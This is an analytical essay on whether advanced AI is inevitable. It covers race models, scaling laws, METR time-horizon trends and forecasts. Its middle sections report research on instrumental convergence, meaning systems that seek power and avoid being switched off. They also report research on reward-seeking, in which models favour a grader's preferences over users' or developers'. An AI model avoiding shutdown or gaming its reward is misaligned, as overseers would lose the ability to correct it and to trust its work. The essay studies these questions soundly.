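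Some of the details are doubtful. David Howell, a historian of Japan, has shown that guns remained common in the Tokugawa countryside, where farmers used them against boar and deer. Japanese gunmaking stagnated rather than being forgotten, because a long peace gave people little reason to improve it. Perry's arrival was also less of a surprise than Dafoe suggests. The domain of Saga, which helped to guard the port of Nagasaki, began building a furnace to cast iron cannon in 1850, after news reached Japan of Britain's victory over China in the Opium War. This weakens the story of a sudden shock but supports Dafoe's point about anticipation, because Saga was responding to another country's defeat.

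Wiblin pointed out that Japan could refuse for so long because it was an island and hard to invade. A state on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. Japan was also at peace internally. The shoguns had subdued the other lords, so no lord could safely gain by building better guns than his neighbour. Both facts fit the theory, which predicts that a society can refuse a useful technology when competition is weak. When competition later became strong, Japan stopped refusing. A change over time within one country is better evidence than a comparison of two countries that differ in many ways, although the shogunate had other troubles by then, including poor finances and discontented samurai.

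The case is much less informative about how a society will respond to pressure. China faced British steamships more than a decade before Perry reached Japan, but its reforms were slower and less thorough, and Japan defeated it in 1895. In Dafoe's theory, a group under pressure will either adopt the technology or lose to those who have it, so both outcomes fit. A historian has to study the politics of the two countries to explain why their responses differed.

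Dafoe chose Japan because it was unusually clear; he told 80,000 Hours that in most cases people also imitate whoever is rich or powerful, even when nobody threatens them. An example chosen for its clarity can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. The steamship already existed when Perry brought it to Japan, so the case is evidence about adoption, not about whether someone would have invented it. Even on adoption, the case gives some encouragement to people who want to delay a technology, since the shogunate managed without modern weapons for about two centuries.

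### A race between two teams

Dafoe's theory is about competition over centuries. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first powerful AI, in which precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

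A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is roughly what overtaking is worth. If the follower holds back, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the follower receives 1 − e when it does. Holding back is therefore worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

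s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5. The follower then gains nothing by overtaking, because it would succeed with a probability of 0.3, and holding back is also worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6). If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the follower could overtake with a safety level of about 0.4, which is better for it than the 0.36 it would get by holding back. Once enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader takes every precaution. The technology and the two teams' abilities are the same in all these cases, and only the teams' enmity differs.

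Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a social fact and suggest reducing it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects. The number of teams is also a social fact, since governments can encourage mergers or fund new competitors. They think the relative importance of capability and risk-taking depends largely on the technology, but even this is partly open to choice, because funders could favour research in which cutting corners gains a team very little.

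What teams know about each other matters too, in a way that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They worked out the chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
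| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, a leader that sees a follower close behind has an incentive to choose very low safety. A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, has to choose one safety level for every situation, and with only two teams, the extra chance of winning from lowering safety does not justify the extra risk. This may weaken the case for more openness among AI companies, but the result is not general. Making capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own when enmity is low and capability matters little. Secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity.

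The model leaves out the possibility that a team might decline to race, or that a government might inspect the teams or punish carelessness. It assumes that every team judges the danger correctly, whereas in reality an optimistic developer might cut corners without believing that it was taking a risk. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although customers may prefer a product that works reliably. The model takes for granted that somebody will build the AI, so it provides no evidence that somebody will. It can only show how the outcome would depend on the conditions of a race. Because its outcomes range from complete safety to near-certain disaster, it gives little support to determinism about consequences.

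### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that if enmity affects safety, so does the way politicians and executives talk about their rivals. They separated the dangers of an actual race, and of somebody winning it, from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. The description can do harm even if no race is under way, because it encourages people to think of other countries as enemies, makes it harder to discuss safety with them, and may start a race. They recommended talking about AI as a shared project with shared benefits instead.

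In the two-team model, rhetoric could lower safety by raising enmity or by convincing the leader that the follower is closer than it is. With a lead of 0.2, an increase in enmity from 0.4 to 1 cuts the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.2. If enmity stays at 0.4 and the lead at 0.2, but alarming speeches convince the leader that its lead is only 0.05, it chooses a safety level of 0.125.

The "missile gap" was a mistake of this kind. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. Rhetoric has the most influence when nobody has good information about the other side, as in the 1950s. It has less influence when a hostile rival really is close behind, because friendlier language will not change what the rival can build. Even then, governments may be able to negotiate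 limits.

### Convergence in AI systems

Competition may lead developers with different aims towards similar technologies. AI risk scholars make a separate but similar-sounding claim about AI systems themselves. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. Stephen Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom later named it. A system trying to cure cancer and one trying to make as many paper clips as possible would both do better with more computing power, and neither would reach its goal if someone switched it off.

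Instrumental convergence applies only if somebody builds systems that pursue goals over long periods, so a person can accept it while rejecting every form of technological determinism. Someone else might think that competition makes advanced AI inevitable but expect the systems to be harmless tools.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the thesis a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that, in a certain class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep many options open, which usually includes avoiding being switched off. The proof concerns perfect strategies for goals drawn from a very wide range, but developers do not pick goals at random, and their training methods do not produce perfect strategies. Researchers therefore still need to ask which tendencies training encourages.

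Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning (RL), in which a developer rewards a model's good answers so that it produces more like them. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, think qualitative arguments have dominated the discussion so far. They offer a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures involved.

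In similar work, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In one simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but some actions also had an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and rarer when it was correlated with low quality. A trait that none of the available actions had could not spread.

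The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a language model. The model's training method compares several answers to one prompt and strengthens those that score above the group's average. In each round, the push towards a behaviour is proportional to the fraction of answers that show it, multiplied by their average advantage (how far they beat the group's average). A behaviour in 2 percent of answers with an advantage of 1 gets the same push as one in 20 percent of answers with an advantage of 0.1. The Beam team could predict changes in behaviour more accurately from frequency and advantage together than from starting frequency alone. They also correctly predicted that certain changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

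AI safety researchers worry particularly about reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever scores well instead of the task its developers intended. Working out what the grader will reward can help a model on every task, unlike a trick that works on only one. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework therefore predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training was diverse enough.

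Experiments on real models have given mixed results. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader's preferences conflicted with those of its users or developers, and versions from later in training followed the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the effect may depend on the training method.

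Selection in training resembles the selection that Dafoe describes, except that a developer sets the reward and can change it when the results are bad, while nobody sets the terms on which states compete. Competition may still affect the developer's choice, since a company in a hurry might reward whatever makes its product look capable. The result about absent traits applies to both kinds of selection. Selection explains why something spreads once it exists, but explains much less about where it came from. Dafoe's theory therefore explains adoption better than invention, although the prospect of an advantage also gives states and firms a reason to invent.

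### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people. The argument does not assume that an AI system seizes power.

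Competition keeps weakening people's influence. A firm that hands decisions to AI may outperform one that waits for a manager's approval, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies can give less weight to what voters want. Each step seems sensible to whoever takes it. Losses in one area also worsen losses in others, because people with less economic power have less political influence to protect themselves. Humanity might permanently lose its ability to change course without anyone intending it.

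Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, welcomes the attention both scenarios give to economics, politics and culture, but calls them essentially determinist because they depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse, but not negative feedback, in which damage provokes a reaction that limits it.

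His historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers of the Swing Riots, who destroyed threshing machines from 1830. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes outside AI companies and in the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. Skilled professionals who lose work to AI may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also expects Europe's labour protections and China's political controls to make AI spread differently there than in the United States, a difference that scenarios predicting one global outcome leave out.

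Jedlička thinks society could react before a technological singularity, the point at which AI outstrips human control or understanding. He uses "social singularity" for a break in the development of society that people cause because they expect a technological one. If enough people believe the threshold is near, they may stop the research that would have led to it, making the expectation self-defeating. But he accepts that the reaction might fail or strengthen the people already in power, and that events could still follow the path Kulveit and colleagues describe.

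The criticism that these models leave out society is fair for some of them. Jedlička quotes one, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, that assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, so it cannot be used to show that society would fail to intervene. The criticism is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is largely about why resistance would become weaker. Workers who strike have power because their employer needs them. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI when studios still depended on their scripts. If AI could write the scripts, the same strike might achieve nothing. As Jedlička acknowledges, Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to strengthen the security forces that a revolution would have to defeat.

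The older examples do not clearly favour either side. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital offence, and the textile machines stayed. The farm labourers in the Swing Riots did better. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on their old scale. But farmers in 1830 still needed labourers for most other work and had to live among them. Both revolts took place while employers still depended on human labour, a condition that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear.

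National differences raise the same difficulty as the case of Tokugawa Japan. A country could protect human jobs by law, but it would lose more by doing so if its rivals grew much richer or better armed by using AI. Jedlička does not say how large a disadvantage a country could tolerate, and describes his mechanisms as a way to widen the range of scenarios, not as a complete predictive model. Kulveit and colleagues do not establish how fast people would lose their bargaining power. If they lose it slowly, voters and workers may have decades to secure laws that outlast it, but if AI can replace most workers within a few years, they would have to organise while many of them still had jobs and saw no urgent reason to.

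## Trends, scaling laws and forecasts

Theories of competition explain why firms and states would want more capable AI, but not how soon they will have it. AI risk scholars rely on measured trends for the second of the four claims about AI, which concerns timing. Some of these trends have been so regular that they resemble laws of nature, which is largely why critics call the reasoning determinist.

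### What a scaling law states

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Its error, or loss, is high when it gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to predict the loss of larger models, which are so expensive that a developer can usually afford to train only one.

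The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and fitted this equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The researchers estimated E, A, B, α and β from their 400 models.

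Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens of training text. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power therefore has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that with ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but learned from more than four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

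*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published Chinchilla constants fitted the original data poorly, but its corrected values still supported increasing model size and training data together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) addressed uncertainty of up to 15.2 percent in the sizes of the 400 models. Correcting the sizes hardly changed the recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

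With the corrected constants, the formula gives these results:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Average probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| A model with 1,000 times Chinchilla's computing power | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| A perfect model | – | – | 1.82 | 16.2% |

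A thousandfold increase in computing power changes the geometric average probability by less than two percentage points. The formula predicts the approximate loss if someone trains a model of a given size on a given amount of text. It does not predict whether that model could prove a theorem or earn back its cost, or whether anyone will pay to train it or buy the result.

Expected sales affect which model a developer trains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A small model costs less each time a customer uses it, so developers who expect many customers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

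A thousandfold increase in computing power takes about 5 years if computing power quadruples each year (4^5 = 1,024), and about 17 years if it grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. The growth rate is not part of the scaling law. It depends on chip prices, electricity supply and investors' willingness to keep paying, which increases with competition between companies.

Better methods also change when a given level of capability is reached. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that moving from Kaplan's scaling law to Hoffmann's reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 1.75 for small models and about 4 for very large ones. A fourfold saving equals one year of growth in computing power if that power quadruples each year, but almost three and a half years if it grows by half each year.

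Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that Kaplan's rule also led the field to train larger and larger models. GPT-3, Gopher and several rivals differed in size, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. So for two years, one of the most visible trends in AI arose partly because developers followed a formula that turned out to be wrong.

### Moore's law and the hardware lottery

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year, and predicted that the trend would continue for another decade. In 1975 he lengthened the expected doubling time to two years. Donald MacKenzie, who had traced the improvement of missile guidance to the expectations of engineers and their funders, argued that Moore's law likewise persists partly because people believe it will. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to double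 their chips' density in two years has to plan for the same date, and so do the firms that supply its lenses and chemicals.

From the 1990s, American chipmakers, and later an international group, set out these expectations in published roadmaps. The roadmaps listed what each future generation of chips would need and which problems were still unsolved, so that firms and universities knew where to direct their research. The industry kept the trend steady by hiring more researchers. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

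Expecting an improvement and funding it did not always produce it. Around 2000 Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade. But faster chips ran too hot, and in 2004 the company cancelled its next high-speed design and turned to putting several processors on one chip. Clock speeds have risen only modestly since. The number of transistors on a chip kept increasing for many years because there was still physical room to make them smaller. MacKenzie's account explains why engineers kept looking for improvements, but it doesn't explain why they kept finding them in transistor density and not in speed.

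*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, describes another way hardware affects the course of research. A research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Researchers knew the main method for training neural networks by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to it. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at the many simultaneous calculations that neural networks need. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

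Deep learning would probably have arrived later if fewer people had bought video games, so Hooker's history is good evidence that timing depends on events outside a field. It is weaker evidence that some other kind of AI would have won. Hooker's examples of approaches that lost include capsule networks, whose operations run slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. Nobody knows how well they would perform on hardware made for them. Scaling laws have the same limit because researchers fit them to the approach that won. They show how that approach improves with more computing power, but not how a neglected one would have improved with the same investment.

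### Maintained and autonomous trends

Both sides accept that chips improve only because engineers work on them, but they disagree about what would happen to a trend if people changed their effort or expectations. Rising effort is one sign that people are maintaining a trend. If an industry needs 18 times as many researchers to keep the same pace, the pace would presumably have fallen without the additional ones.

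It also helps to know whether a trend began before anyone could aim at it. Moore based his law on chips that engineers had made before he proposed it. Similarly, in March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure based on how long a task takes a person. When it applied the measure to older models, it found that the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The developers of those models could not have been aiming at a target that nobody had proposed. This counts against the idea that METR's measure created the trend, but not against the idea that investment did, since spending grew throughout those years.

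In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed, though they were very unsure, that no company carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's in the year after OpenAI released that model in February 2025. Models kept improving anyway, largely because developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. If the guess is right, the trend in capability did not depend on larger training runs alone, because developers who wanted better models turned to other methods when larger runs became less attractive.

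The most informative experiment would be for all the leading developers to halve their spending for two years. If capabilities still improved at the same rate, cheaper chips and openly published ideas would be enough to sustain the trend. If progress slowed sharply, the companies' spending would have been responsible. Observers would learn much less from a cut by a single company, because its rivals might take its customers and staff. For the same reason, a trend that ten competing companies maintain can be as hard for any one of them to stop as a trend that nobody maintains, so proposals to pace development usually involve several companies or governments.

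### How METR measures capability

METR's time horizon measure provides the most widely cited trend in AI forecasting. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take these professionals two hours, which models usually finish much faster.

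According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that took people about four minutes. Anthropic's models reached an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a larger set of tasks, including much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the older rate.

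The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal steps on the chart may also not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length had little effect on its difficulty for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of Claude's rise from four minutes to an hour and a half fell in this easier range, so the later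 rise to 12 hours may have been the greater achievement, although it was a smaller multiple.

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, but most jobs are messier. The November update included work that requires judgment, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

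Companies' records of their own work show a similar gap between benchmark results and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with the length of real research tasks that models complete inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own work, none met its standard for an employee. People who use METR's chart to predict when AI will replace office workers are therefore likely to expect it too soon.

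### The record of the forecasters

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, later checked its numerical predictions and found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Their errors were mostly overestimates. They expected a score of 85 percent on a well-known test of software repair by mid-2025, when the best model reached 74.5 percent. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than they had predicted.

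AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group was looking for alternatives to METR's time-horizon measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knew how long a time horizon such automation would require, and that people who disagreed about the shape of the curve reached very different dates from the same data.

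The largest change came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

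Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, the chance of that had been less than 4 percent. They now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI that a company would prefer to its whole staff of human researchers, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

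They reached these dates by several methods, which gave results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods use either METR's assessment or Anthropic's reports about its own staff and tasks, so the results are less independent than they appear. Outsiders can check only part of that evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the information METR considered most useful, on the grounds that the details could help other developers.

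The November forecast is also conditional on no large, deliberate slowdown, and its authors published it partly to argue for one. They want the industry to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement. They are confident about timing but do not think the outcome is fixed. Their forecast could still encourage the race they want to stop if rival companies respond by investing more.

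Forecasters outside the group have also had to revise their expectations. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. The working week that Faisal reports is about 40 hours, so the November result was already near the top of her range.

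Mathematics has produced the clearest surprises. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the world's best high-school students (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). By December 2026, AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's October release, in which one model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems. The proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important. Leech and colleagues put the average computing cost of a result at very roughly $100 to $1,000.

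Several sceptical predictions about capability have therefore failed. A few years ago people mocked language models for multiplying numbers unreliably, and some concluded that systems trained to predict text would never do original mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. A more modest prediction, that AI would mainly be good at finding counterexamples, has failed too. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent. Predictions that progress would level off in 2025 or 2026 were also wrong. It may still level off, since the beginning of an S-shaped curve looks exponential and where a ceiling might be cannot be inferred from METR's data.

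### AI as normal technology

A person can accept all these results and still doubt that AI will change society quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Narayanan's slides of the same name divide the process of social change into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users then learn what to do with it, and organisations and laws adapt last. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a more capable model mostly speeds up the first.

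In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call the rejection of technological determinism one of their core premises. One reason they give is that a technology's effects emerge from how people use it, so nobody can work them out from the technology alone. A related reason is that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives individuals and governments many opportunities to influence what happens. They also describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, which makes it a deliberate attempt at the kind of influence MacKenzie found in the chip industry.

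Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from a rival's essay, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). They consider its predictions about the technology strikingly accurate but its predictions about society mostly wrong, and they say that Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast. Few people foresaw how many users would form attachments to AI companions. One essay is a small sample, but it supports treating claims about when AI capabilities will arrive separately from claims about their consequences.

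Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that much depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even a self-improving system would face external limits, because improving its own design would not speed up a hospital's procurement or a change in the law. They cite air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Other critics reply that slow adoption is a result of how institutions work and does not limit what the technology can eventually do.

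Alexander also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how far AI could surpass human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They think good forecasters are already close to the best possible result, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting accuracy, so there is no reason to expect them to be near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor say this misses their point, because they count tools and training as part of human ability.

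In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that language models had passed the median public forecaster but were still about 20 percent behind the best human forecasters. Its trend line pointed to parity with the best by mid-2027. These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about trained people, but the gap it depends on has been closing.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In a 2025 controlled study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the listener. Changing someone's mind in a debate is easier than getting them to act against their own interests, so the study only partly tests the prediction. Their 2025 statement that the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI also looks much weaker now that METR attributes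 most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, although people there still choose the research directions.

In a July 2026 keynote at a leading machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan explained why he was not very worried about self-improving AI and still called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". That condition makes the view easier to defend but less useful for planning, because the two sides disagree mainly about whether a discontinuity is coming.

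### How fast AI is spreading

Outside the AI companies, the record so far mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of adoption. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after their first release. Use rose sharply only when OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who expect much faster change, agree that the AI agents of 2025 that could operate a computer struggled to find widespread use. Anthropic also thinks today's models have only begun to spread through the wider economy.

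Critics object that Narayanan and Kapoor measured adoption with surveys of adults, which leave out businesses that build models into their own software and probably miss the heaviest users. The critics also think social media and smartphones, which spread over years rather than decades, are a better comparison than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now, and they call for measuring the present better before putting more effort into prediction.

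Electric motors also spread slowly at first. The economic historian Paul David found that they supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations, and about half by 1920. By comparison, ChatGPT appeared only four years ago. The rapid growth of OpenAI's revenue shows that many customers find the products worth paying for. Nothing in this record suggests that adoption has stopped, so it is stronger evidence against fast adoption than against eventual adoption.

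Adoption has been much faster at the companies that develop AI. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80 percent by May 2026. The people who build AI face few of the usual obstacles to adopting it because they understand it, can check much of its work automatically and need nobody else's permission to use it.

AI risk scholars are most concerned about what happens inside a few companies. Hospitals, schools and government offices could take decades to reorganise around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while AI companies automate most of their own research within a few years. Slow adoption elsewhere would then give workers and regulators time to adjust to today's systems, but would do little to delay much more capable ones. It could delay them indirectly if disappointing sales made investors unwilling to fund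 the next round of training. So far, revenue has grown quickly enough to keep investors interested.

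## Simultaneous invention and cases of restraint

A measured trend shows what one group of developers did, but not what would have happened without them. Comparisons across many technologies give better evidence about that. If separate people keep making the same invention at about the same time, no single inventor is indispensable, which supports the claim that someone will build whatever is possible. That claim is too strong if people keep turning down feasible, tempting inventions. Scholars have compiled long lists of both kinds of case, but usually by searching for the kind they wanted to discuss.

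### Lists of multiple discoveries

The sociologist William Ogburn and his colleague Dorothy Thomas published the best-known early list of simultaneous inventions in a 1922 article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* It has nearly 150 discoveries that two or more people made independently, such as calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz) and natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas thought that every generation has plenty of able people, so the timing of an invention depends mainly on whether the culture already has its component parts. An article in *The Psychologist* applies the same reasoning to the electric lamp, arguing that someone else would have invented it if Thomas Edison or Joseph Swan had never lived.

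In 1961, the sociologist Robert K. Merton called independent multiple discovery "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one" and thought that discoveries with a single discoverer were the ones that needed explaining. He suspected that many of those were also multiples, because a scientist who hears that someone else has published usually drops the work and leaves no trace of it.

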